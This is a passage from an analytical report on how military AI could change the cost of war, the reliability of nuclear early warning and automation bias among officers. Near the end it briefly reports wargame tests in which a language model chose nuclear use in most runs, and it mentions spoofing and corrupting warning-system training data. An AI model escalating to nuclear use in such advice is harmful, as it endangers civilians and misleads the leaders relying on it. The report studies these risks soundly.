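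The sum needs separate figures for different kinds of conflict, since q is presumably far lower for a cyberattack or a war between two small states than for a war between the United States and China. The terms also affect each other. Officers have more reason to believe a false alarm during a crisis, so a change that causes more crises can raise the accident risk even if the sensors work as well as before. But the cost of war includes only the nuclear risk that fighting adds. An accident risk that is the same in war and peace does not make leaders more reluctant to fight, because they cannot avoid it by keeping the peace.

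## Does military AI make war cheaper, and for whom?

Military AI probably makes war cheaper for states that can fight from a distance and replace the machines they lose. It helps much less with taking and holding ground, and civilians may suffer more of the harm. The effect on the chance of war depends on which side's costs fall. In the worked example, halving the cost of war for the state making demands doubled the chance of war, whereas halving it for its rival reduced that chance to zero.

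The weapons range from remotely piloted aircraft, which a person flies from a distant base, to autonomous ones, which software steers and sometimes aims. They affect soldiers' lives, money, political support and harm to civilians in different ways, and most of these losses also grow the longer the war lasts.

### Soldiers' lives

For most of history, anyone who wanted to hurt an enemy had to come within reach of the enemy's weapons. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) describes how armies have long replaced people with tanks, artillery and aircraft but still needed human judgement at the front. A remote pilot can exercise that judgement from another continent, and software may take over part of it. Rich countries save the most from replacing soldiers, since machines are cheap there and the public is unwilling to lose soldiers.

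These machines protect their operators, but they make the battlefield more dangerous for everyone still on it. Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, notes that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather forces in one place. This should hurt an invader more than a defender, because an invader usually has to assemble troops and move them across open ground. Dougherty (2026), in *Achieving Breakthrough*, compares this to 1914, when armies designed for movement were digging trenches within months. In Ukraine, soldiers have died in large numbers even though both sides rely heavily on drones. So an attacker now loses fewer people in a bombing campaign than it once did, but it may lose more in an invasion.

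Jensen argues that swarms of drones that operate together can make offensives viable again if commanders have a clear concept for using them. He explores how US forces could do this in Kaliningrad, the South China Sea and the Baltics. Kaliningrad is Russian territory, so even if swarms saved soldiers' lives in conventional fighting there, the risk of nuclear retaliation would remain.

Robots might also make it cheaper to hold territory after a victory. Controlling a population takes many people, and bombers and submarines are of little use for it. Gartzke thinks the labour cost of occupation helped end European colonialism, and that cheap ground robots on patrol could make conquest attractive again. This is more speculative than the argument about air strikes. Israel already patrols its borders with remotely controlled systems, but a border is much simpler to police than a hostile city.

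### What an enemy attacks instead of soldiers

Gartzke's main argument is that war will not stay cheap, because destroying machines often fails to achieve what states fight for. States use force either to take something directly (conquest) or to hurt an opponent until it agrees to do something (coercion). Coercion, unlike conquest, needs the loser's consent, so it works only if the loser would rather give in than go on suffering.

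A battle between robots reveals little about either side's willingness to suffer, though it can show whose robots are better. A state that sends only machines may even look half-hearted, since it might have stayed out if fighting had required more sacrifice.

If a rich country attacks a weaker opponent using only robots, the opponent can destroy the robots, but the rich country will replace them. To make it stop, the opponent has to hurt people. Because the rich country has no people on the battlefield, Gartzke expects the opponent to attack leaders, supply lines, allies and eventually civilians. In Somalia in 1993, killing 18 American soldiers was enough to persuade President Clinton to withdraw. If no soldiers had been within reach, fighters using the same strategy would have had to attack other people.

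An opponent that won't attack civilians has to concede. Automation could therefore prevent some wars, because the weaker side can see that it would lose. But it could also encourage the use of force in places that previously weren't worth a soldier's life. In one passage Gartzke predicts that automation will mainly move conflict around rather than change its frequency, but he concludes overall that conflict will become more frequent and less decisive. These predictions are hard to reconcile. The total amount of conflict depends on how many weak states give in compared with how many new fights become worth fighting, and the theory doesn't provide either number.

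If both sides have robot armies, the side whose robots lose can still refuse the winner's terms and build more robots. The winner may then bomb the loser's factories and, if that fails, its people. Gartzke compares this to the Second World War, when Britain and the United States invested in bombers partly to avoid the casualties of trench warfare. When their crews could not hit military targets accurately, the Allies turned to mass bombing of built-up areas, and many more civilians died.

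No war without human combatants has ever taken place, so all of this rests on theory and analogy. The analogy with wartime bombing is imperfect, because modern weapons are far more accurate and a government can keep hitting factories and command posts instead of switching to cities, as earlier governments did. Gartzke replies that accuracy doesn't help if the enemy refuses to give in, as when coalition bombing in 1991 failed to make Saddam Hussein leave Kuwait.

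Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, suggests that the targets of automated weapons may test their enemy's resolve by attacking civilians, widening or prolonging the war. He cites a study by Gartzke and James Igoe Walsh of American drone strikes and militant violence in Pakistan as a sign that this already happens. But that campaign was against militants, and a state with cities and factories of its own has more to lose by attacking civilians.

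### Political support at home

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* (2019) argues that military robots make war politically easier by sparing the lives of a country's own citizens. The votes of members of Congress with draft-age sons give this argument some support.

Governments may still face political pressure over a war with fewer casualties. Global Security Review expects public debate to shift from casualties to debt, lost hardware and dwindling stocks of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming weapons. A government that keeps firing expensive interceptors at cheap drones could win individual engagements and still lose the war. But governments can delay much of this pressure by borrowing to cover the losses, which they can't do with casualties.

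It is also unclear how much the public cares whether robots do the fighting. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a hypothetical military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence. This result can't rule out a small effect, and it may not apply to countries where voters can remove a leader over casualties. But it is evidence against the assumption that people everywhere will support a war more readily if machines can fight it.

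Automation might also make leaders less dependent on their citizens. Gartzke argues that democracy exists partly because large populations are hard to coerce, and that machines able to subdue people abroad could also do so at home. He calls this highly speculative. If he is right, more countries would have leaders with a high political bias, in Jackson and Morelli's sense.

### Defending a third country

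The RAND dissertation also uses game theory to model a confrontation in which one major power considers using force against a third country and another major power tries to deter it. Autonomous weapons may raise the chance of war by improving the prospects of success, reducing the economic costs of war and increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is guaranteed, and each would give America's competitors only a marginal extra incentive to attack.

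To counter this, the dissertation recommends that the United States focus on technology that improves its chance of winning or lowers its mobilisation costs (the costs of getting forces ready and into position), rather than technology that lowers fighting costs (the costs of combat itself).

A simplified version of the protector's decision helps to explain the distinction. Suppose that saving the third country is worth V to the protector, that it would succeed with probability p, and that mobilising costs m and fighting costs f. It will intervene if

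p × V > m + f.

If V is 1, p is 0.6, m is 0.3 and f is 0.4, the protector stays out, because m + f (0.7) is more than pV (0.6). Cutting either cost by 0.2 would bring it in, so the inequality alone doesn't show why mobilisation should matter more. It may matter more because of timing. Once the protector has mobilised, it has already incurred m and only has to weigh f against pV. Since 0.4 is less than 0.6, it will now fight if the attacker goes ahead. Lower mobilisation costs therefore make it easier for the protector to reach the point where its threat to fight is believable. Lower fighting costs do this too, but they also make the protector readier to start wars of its own.

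Because robots are easier to mobilise than troops, a state can send them more often, but doing so is a weaker signal of determination to its rival.

### What the machines cost

AI could save money by letting a state replace a few expensive weapons with many cheap ones. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) lists quantity versus quality as one of the competitions AI could change. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* cites the report's estimate that a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20 fighter. The robotic fighter needs no cockpit, ejection seat or pilot training, and an air force could store it for years, much like a missile.

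The analysis uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition that dates from the First World War. If every unit can fire at any enemy unit, a larger force does more damage and also spreads the damage it suffers over more targets. As *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College, explains, doubling the size of a force therefore makes it four times as powerful, while making each unit more lethal raises its power only in proportion. In symbols,

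fighting strength = lethality of each unit × (number of units)².

Germany's Me 262 jet had a lethality advantage of roughly 9 to 1 over the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. Under Lanchester's square law, which multiplies a force's lethality by the square of its size, three times as many Mustangs could match it. The RAND report applies the same ratio to 300 high-quality autonomous fighters facing 950 simpler drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win. The law implies that they would destroy all 300 fighters and lose about 650 drones.

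The larger force is cheaper if the aircraft price ratio is greater than the square root of the lethality ratio. The table assumes the report's price ratio of 4.7.

| Lethality advantage of the better aircraft | Number of cheap aircraft needed to match each one | Cost of the cheap force compared with the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 2 | 43% |
| 9 to 1 | 3 | 64% |
| 16 to 1 | 4 | 85% |
| 25 to 1 | 5 | 106% |

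According to the report, 9 to 1 is probably about the largest advantage anyone could achieve against a sophisticated opponent. If so, a state could offset the best aircraft in the world for roughly two-thirds of their price.

The price ratio is the weakest part of this calculation. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, most of the cost of building a fighter does not come from accommodating a pilot. An uncrewed aircraft with the same range, sensors and weapons might therefore not be much cheaper. If it cost half as much, the same budget would offset a lethality advantage of only 4 to 1. The square law also assumes that all 950 drones can reach the battle and find targets.

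Expensive weapons have another advantage. A superior weapon can weaken an enemy without destroying anything, for example by forcing it to keep its aircraft further away or spend money on protecting them. *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, calls this virtual attrition. Lanchester's equations omit it because they count only the units that each side destroys.

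The timing of spending also matters. A state has already paid for the drones it has in storage, so a leader deciding whether to fight has to consider only the cost of operating and replacing them. Each war could therefore be cheaper to start even if the state spends more on defence overall.

### When both sides have cheap weapons

Cheap weapons can also help the state under attack. CSBA describes American hopes of stopping a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by turning the approaches to the island into an "unmanned hellscape". An invasion fleet consists of large, expensive ships that take years to replace, so a defender with enough cheap weapons could make an invasion much more expensive without matching the attacker's budget. An attacker that foresees this has reason to demand less.

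The defender's costs may also rise, because it has to protect cities, airfields and power stations against cheap drones that could strike any of them. The state with fewer valuable targets may therefore gain most from cheap weapons, whichever side started the war.

Any saving also depends on how quickly rivals respond. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an Army War College article from August 2026, warns that if adversaries field autonomous systems, develop countermeasures and mass-produce equipment faster, periods of American superiority will be shorter, and that superiority will erode during long operations. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2026) finds that the United States would need alternatives to Chinese components to mass-produce autonomous drones, and that those alternatives don't yet exist. In a long war between the two countries, China's factories could matter more than any American lead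 in software.

A longer war can cancel out the savings. If drones halve the monthly cost of fighting but make the war last three times as long, its total cost rises by half. Gartzke gives several reasons to expect longer wars. Fighting with machines reveals little about resolve, so each side can keep hoping that the other will soon give up. The weaker side avoids decisive battles, and a loser that has suffered few deaths can rearm and try again. Rivals might exchange small attacks almost continuously, with a risk of escalation.

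Some wars in which one side had much better technology, such as the 1991 Gulf War, have been short. Gartzke argues that the fighting in these wars ends quickly because the winner has limited aims, and that the dispute continues afterward. If so, cheap weapons could lead to several brief wars over an issue that one bloodier war would have settled.

### Why AI may work less well in war

These savings depend on the software working in combat, and Lindsay doubts that it often will. Machine learning makes prediction easier, in the broad sense of filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a tank. To use a prediction, an organisation also needs good data and a clear judgement about what it wants. Companies can often obtain both because laws, technical standards and business routines are fairly stable. Both are harder to obtain in war, because enemies deceive each other,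 conditions change suddenly, and commanders and politicians disagree about their aims.

Lindsay compares war with eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks suited to machine learning. War rarely meets these conditions, which include having many past examples to learn from, clear goals with measurable results, and a problem that doesn't change quickly. The main exception is tolerance for errors, because commanders accept many mistakes on a battlefield, though not in nuclear operations. AI may even make the conditions harder to meet by speeding up war, which makes the problem change more quickly.

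Lindsay gives an early example, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which was President Reagan's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on its software because he believed nobody could make the software reliable. Engineers would have to guess how enemy missiles and decoys would behave, and could never test the system under realistic conditions. Military programmers often fix software in the field, but they could not do so during a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

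Lindsay therefore expects AI to be most useful in work that resembles civilian administration, such as logistics, personnel and intelligence analysis. He also expects armies that use it to depend more on people, who must maintain the data and repair the systems. The Carnegie Endowment paper, which draws on interviews with American officials, Ukrainian soldiers and defence companies, describes a similar pattern in the US armed forces. They increasingly use AI for decision support and intelligence analysis, but find autonomous vehicles and aircraft harder to adopt. To use drones to full effect, they would need new doctrine, training and supply chains, which they might not have time to develop in a major war.

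Parts of Lindsay's argument are out of date. One of the eight conditions is that a task should not require long chains of reasoning or common sense, and language models have become much better at both since 2023. They can also help engineers repair software faster. Ukraine has shown that a country can adopt and modify drones quickly during a war. But a better model still lacks data on tactics that an enemy has just invented, and it can't settle a disagreement within a government about what the war is for. AI is therefore likely to save more in a repetitive air campaign than in the opening weeks of a war against a capable and unfamiliar enemy.

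### The cost that leaders expect

Leaders have to choose war or peace before they know how many lives and how much money a war will take. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that wars often occur when an aggressor thinks it can win quickly and fairly easily, frequently because of new technology. It warns that AI could encourage such thinking, for example by appearing to offer a quick way to eliminate an enemy's leadership.

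Germany went to war in 1914 with excellent railways and a plan to defeat France quickly before turning on Russia. The war lasted four years, and Germany lost. In 1941 Hitler expected to defeat the Soviet Union so quickly that he sent troops deep into the country without winter coats. The United States later expected helicopters and bombing to defeat the Viet Cong, and in 2003 the Bush administration hoped that precision strikes would make the war in Iraq easy. Vladimir Putin made a similar mistake about Ukraine in 2022.

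These cases show how damaging such mistakes can be, but not how often new technology causes them. The listed wars all went badly, and Brookings acknowledges that rapid victories sometimes happen. A proper test would also include states that acquired a promising new weapon and stayed at peace. Technology also wasn't always the main source of the error. Brookings suggests that Putin's confidence may have come from the easy seizure of Crimea in 2014.

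Iraq illustrates how AI could mislead leaders even if it performs well. American forces overthrew Saddam Hussein quickly, and most of their losses came afterwards. An army can use tests and exercises to estimate how its drones will perform in the first week, but it can learn much less from them about an insurgency or a third year of fighting. Uncrewed weapons also reduce the losses that are easiest to foresee, especially the attacker's early casualties. Attacks on civilians, empty stockpiles and a long stalemate are harder to predict. The losses leaders expect from a war could therefore fall by more than the actual losses, and leaders would make demands as if the whole reduction were real.

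Experience may correct some of this optimism. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that strategic air power failed in the war on Iran even with help from AI. Governments that agree should be less confident about the next air campaign. But software changes so quickly that leaders can easily tell themselves the latest version would have succeeded.

AI may also make it harder to estimate an enemy's strength. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND report predicts that armies will use AI to coordinate decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops when satellites can't see them. A defender that hides its forces this way is harder to destroy, but it may look weaker than it is. An attacker could then start a war it would have avoided had it known the defender's real strength.

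## Would AI make false alarms of nuclear attack more or less dangerous?

AI would probably reduce the number of false alarms, but it could make those that remain more dangerous, because officers who trust a warning system are less likely to question it. The chance of accidental nuclear war could rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger. Several of the best-documented false alarms happened between 1979 and 1983. People caught all of them, and how they did so helps show what AI might change.

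### How people caught earlier false alarms

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had overnight command of Serpukhov-15, a secret bunker where the military monitored its early-warning satellites. The satellites reported one American missile, then another, and eventually five (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). Petrov had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and no radar had confirmed these. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for missile exhaust.

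*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) probably overstates the danger when it says that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. At least three levels of command stood between his bunker and a decision to act, and Soviet forces appear to have planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory before firing. If nobody had corrected the alarm, the General Staff might have issued a preliminary command that readied its missiles to retaliate. This would have been dangerous in a tense year, but still some way from war.

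The American record is more detailed. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated false alerts for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. When sensors picked up something suspicious, duty officers at the main command posts held a missile display conference. If they could not rule out a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers and began preparing the forces to survive an attack. The last stage, a missile attack conference, would include the president. In the eighteen months to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about detections that might threaten North America. Four alarms reached the second stage and none reached the third.

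| Date | What set off the alarm | Where the error arose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar tracked a rocket body falling out of orbit and reported a missile launch | Interpreting a real object |
| 9 November 1979 | Software simulating a Soviet attack got into the live warning system | Computers |
| 15 March 1980 | Soviet submarines fired four missiles in training, and the projected path of one looked unusual | Interpreting a real launch |
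| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip put false missile counts into messages | Communications |

The November 1979 alarm began at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which was using simulation software to test its computers. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, the latter without the president. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and the radar sites reported no missiles.

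In one of these incidents, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at three in the morning saying that 250 missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. A minute before he meant to call the president, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates the incident to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

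The June alarm came from a message that NORAD constantly sent the other command posts to check that its lines were working. The message had the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed and replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Strategic Air Command saw 2 missiles on its display, then 200, and ordered its bomber crews to start their engines.

Within minutes, staff at all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not fit the pattern of a plausible attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. The staff could make these comparisons because they received some satellite and radar data directly, as well as through NORAD. Even so, the alert lasted about half an hour, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was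 no threat. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false numbers returned and bomber crews started their engines again.

### What better pattern recognition could prevent

Better pattern recognition could have helped with the falling rocket body, the Soviet training launch and the 1983 satellite alarm, because in all three a sensor detected something real and the system misread it. It would not have helped with the other two American alarms, which arose later in the warning system, after the sensors. Software that checked NORAD's outgoing messages against the raw sensor data would have exposed the faulty chip immediately, but this didn't require AI. NORAD fixed the problem with ordinary error-checking and a screen that let its staff see, for the first time, what it was sending.

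Reducing false alarms usually means missing more attacks. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites compared each source of heat with the known signatures of Soviet missiles, and that other things in the atmosphere and on the ground could look similar. If the software scores each event by how closely it resembles a missile and raises an alarm above some threshold, lowering the threshold catches more missiles but also sets off more alarms for fires and reflections. Machine learning could separate the scores of missiles from those of everything else, which would allow both fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks.

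A government that fears a surprise attack above all may choose to use that improvement to catch the faintest launches by lowering the alarm threshold, and false alarms may then not fall at all. But frequent false alarms can also cause missed attacks. The Defense Secretary's memo to President Carter about the false alarms of May and June 1980, published by the National Security Archive, raises the concern that such alarms could lead people to ignore a real one.

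AI could also save time. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, learned of the supposed launch from a submarine off Oregon on 3 October 1979. Odom said afterwards that it made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left. Horowitz argues that faster recognition could give leaders more time to deliberate. An extra minute would help a great deal when they have only five to decide. In June 1980, however, conferences and procedures, rather than slow computers, took up most of the half-hour alert, even though NORAD reported early on that its sensors showed nothing.

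### Training without any real attacks

A machine-learning system needs examples, and there are no recordings of a nuclear missile attack. Test flights and space launches show what a single missile looks like. But engineers have to simulate an attack by hundreds of missiles, with decoys, jamming and damaged sensors, and Horowitz says relying on simulations increases the risk of a flaw in the algorithm. Simulations include their designers' guesses about how the enemy would attack, though people make such guesses too. Petrov's belief that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles helped him recognize a false alarm, but it would have misled him if the United States had begun with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts.

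The lack of attacks also limits what tests can prove. There are no real cases from which to calculate a detection rate, so a figure such as 99 per cent has to come from simulations. The false-alarm rate can be tested on real events. If a system handles n independent events without a false alarm, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that its true false-alarm rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 per cent therefore takes about 30,000 events without a false alarm. Warning systems that pick up thousands of suspicious events a year can supply that many, especially if engineers can replay old recordings. But the rule applies only if future events resemble past ones, and a crisis would bring unusual flights, exercises and jamming.

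An opponent can also create unusual cases deliberately. Spoofing means feeding a sensor or program false signals so that it reports something that isn't there or misses a real attack. An adversary could spoof a warning system to hide an attack, and a third party could do it to start a war between two others. Someone with access to the training data could corrupt the software before it enters service. Researchers have made images that look like noise to a person but that neural networks label with high confidence. A low false-alarm rate in tests against clouds and fires therefore provides little assurance against someone searching for inputs that fool the system.

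### How often an alarm would be real

Even a very accurate system produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that one suspicious event in 100,000 is a real attack, that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of harmless events. If π is the share of events that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

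dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

Ten million events would include 100 attacks, and the system would catch 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. The table compares some improvements.

| System | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Detects every attack | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
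| A tenth as many false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| A hundredth as many false alarms | 99 | 100 | 50% |

Detecting every real attack hardly changes how likely an alarm is to be real. Cutting false alarms tenfold makes an alarm nine times as likely to be real, but 91 per cent of alarms are still false.

The answer also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If one event in 1,000 is an attack, as officers might assume in a severe crisis, an alarm from the original system is real about half the time, and an alarm from the improved system is real 91 per cent of the time. The calm of November 1979 was therefore a good reason to doubt that an attack was under way. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same alarms could have had much worse results during serious tension, or if they had coincided with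 Soviet missile tests.

Adding a second sensor can help more than improving the first. Suppose the prior chance of an attack is still 1 in 100,000, and a radar is as accurate as the original satellites and makes its errors independently of them. If both raise an alarm, the chance of a real attack is 91 per cent. If the satellites raise an alarm but the radar, which should also see the missiles by then, detects nothing, the chance is about 1 in 10,000. Petrov and the American officers made roughly this comparison.

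That comparison depends on the two sensors failing separately. If one program interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a single flaw could make them appear to agree. Software that fuses hundreds of sensors into one picture, as the Pentagon wants for missile defence, could also hide that one of them detected nothing. In June 1980, staff could check the processed warning against some of the raw data. They would lose that check if an AI system replaced the raw data with a confidence score.

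### When officers trust the new system more

A warning officer decides whether to pass each alarm to senior commanders. Suppose officers using the original system reject 99 per cent of its false alarms, so 100 of the 10,000 in the example get through. The new system produces only 1,000 false alarms, but if officers trust it more and reject only half of them, 500 get through. Senior commanders then receive five times as many false alarms, even though the new system produces a tenth as many.

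The improvement reduces the number that get through only if officers still reject more than 90 per cent. In general, the number is

false alarms × share that officers accept,

so a tenfold cut in false alarms can absorb a tenfold rise in the share accepted, and no more. Some extra trust is reasonable, since an alarm from the new system is nine times as likely to be real. But an officer who accepts half of the false ones is going well beyond that. Officers would also see a false alarm a tenth as often, and so have less practice at recognising one.

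A false alarm that gets through can be dangerous even without causing a launch, because it can put bombers on alert and the other side may notice. After the November 1979 incident, Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, starting a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. If both countries used AI to look for signs of an attack, each system could detect the other side's precautions and treat them as further evidence of an attack.

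### Evidence on automation bias

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to the equipment meant to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles, and to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. These cases show that trained crews can act on a machine's mistake with fatal results. But the equipment, the procedures and the people all failed together, so we can't tell from these cases how much automation bias contributed.

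Laboratory studies separate these causes better. In work by Linda Skitka and colleagues that Horowitz cites, people who monitored a display with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people who had no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. A later review found that people make more of these errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. These findings support the assumption that people would question a better warning system less, although the tasks were very different from nuclear warning.

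Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to distinguish their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice labeled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

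People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject. People who had done well when practising were also less likely to switch. But the figures include people who switched because the advice was good, so they measure reliance on AI rather than error.

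A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university, using only the easier rounds, where participants could check the right answer for themselves. Across all these rounds, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, cadets wrongly switched to its answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill.

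These rates give a rough check on the worked example. If warning officers accepted false alarms from the new system at the cadets' rate, about 83 of the 1,000 would get through, slightly fewer than the 100 under the old system. At the public's rate, about 182 would. The margin of error for the cadets' rate runs from 4 to 12 per cent, which includes the break-even rate of 10 per cent. So the experiment doesn't support an acceptance rate as high as half, but it also doesn't show that fewer false alarms would get through with the better sensor.

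Warning officers might do better than the cadets because so much is at stake. But they might do worse, because participants in the experiment gave their own answer before seeing the advice, while an officer looking at a processed alarm may have no independent view. Kahn and colleagues surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so military training may not explain the whole difference between the two groups. They also could not test whether people miss an attack because the machine raises no alarm.

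They also found, less reassuringly, that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. It is sensible to trust a well-tested system more, but a nuclear warning system would be among the most heavily tested software in the armed forces, so officers would be least inclined to question its remaining errors.

The opposite error, rejecting good advice, was much more common. Both groups ignored correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, though some participants may have done so because they were confident in their first answer. In a warning centre, the correct advice might be that no attack is under way. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, and the crew, under extreme stress,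 overruled it.

All these studies concern people who know they are dealing with a machine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the intelligence in front of them. Shanahan also expects time pressure and stress to worsen automation bias, and an error in one program to spread to others that use its output. Petrov knew that his alarm came from a satellite system and could ask whether radar had also detected missiles, but a president reading a summary that draws on several AI systems might not know what to check.

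### Too much trust, too little, and the right amount

Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that the danger will change as people gain experience with AI. At first they overestimate what AI can do. He thinks AI poses the greatest risk to strategic stability at this stage, when automation bias is most likely. Armed forces might rely too heavily on AI for early warning, or take chances in a crisis because they believe it gives them better surveillance.

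Disappointment or an accident may then produce a trust gap, in which the technology keeps improving but people trust it less than they should. Horowitz compares this with the American Civil War, when Union generals kept muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. In early warning, he predicts false alarms that good software could have caught, because commanders declined to use it or ignored its results. Experience eventually brings calibration, when people's expectations match what the technology can do, and he expects the fewest errors of either kind at that point.

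In the worked example, the number of false alarms that get through depends on how officers respond to the new sensor. If they trust it too much, 500 get through. If they distrust it and keep the old system, 100 do. If they adopt it and still reject 99 per cent of its false alarms, the number falls to 10.

Horowitz accepts that some technologies don't follow this path. DVD players, for example, improved steadily without a period of hype. He also suggests that a little too much distrust of AI might be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias. He accepts that direct evidence is missing because states are only beginning to bring AI into nuclear systems, so it is "hard to make a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one", about the effect on stability.

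The last stage may also be hard to reach, because people usually learn how far to trust a tool by seeing when it is right and wrong. Warning officers would see plenty of false alarms but might never see a real attack, so they could not learn how reliably the system detects one. AI software also changes quickly, and experience with one version may be a poor guide to the next. Two rivals could be at different stages, with one trusting its system too much and the other trusting its own too little.

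### How far testing can help

Horowitz also gives the main argument against expecting the worst, which is that militaries and leaders have their own reasons to be careful. Armed forces want their systems to work and test them rigorously. Concern that AI can't be fully validated for critical tasks is already a major obstacle to its adoption by the US military. Leaders want to control escalation, so they have reason to avoid fully automated warning and to train operators against automation bias. Tired or badly trained people also make fatal mistakes, so leaving AI out isn't automatically safer. But Horowitz acknowledges that a government afraid of losing its ability to retaliate might accept more risk.

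The American response to the alarms of 1979 and 1980 partly supports him. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by Congress's auditors, found that NORAD had built a separate site for developing and testing software, to keep test data from getting into the live system again. NORAD also stopped formatting its line checks as attack warnings. Strategic Air Command had told its duty officer to alert the bomber force at any indication of an attack. After the alarms, it told him that under most conditions he should first compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data.

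But these repairs came after the alarms, and the ones made after the November 1979 alarm did not prevent the failure of June 1980, which had a different cause. Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday set off another false alert. He relied on "human safeguards", the people reading the data, to prevent any irreversible action. Automation bias would weaken those safeguards, so testing only the software is not enough.

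Armed forces can also test the people, by inserting false alarms into exercises and recording how often officers accept them with and without AI. In the worked example, if officers using the new system accepted more than 10 per cent of false alarms, the system would have increased the danger. The exercises would have to run on equipment disconnected from the live network, because the false alarm of November 1979 began as a simulated attack.

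## Does advice from AI make leaders readier to escalate?

Advice from AI should make war less likely if it gives leaders a more accurate picture of a rival, but more likely if it only makes them more confident in a wrong one. There is little direct evidence of how leaders would respond to such advice in a crisis. In most experiments, language models play national leaders or their advisers in a game, and the results depend heavily on the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers in one test and in at least 93 per cent of runs in another.

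### What better information could prevent

In the worked example, A's best demand carried a 12.5 per cent risk of war because A knew only that war would cost B between 0.1 and 0.5 of the value of the prize. Suppose AI analysis of B's army, economy and politics narrows that range to between 0.2 and 0.4. A's best demand is then 0.7, which B will accept wherever its cost lies in that range, so the risk of war falls to zero.

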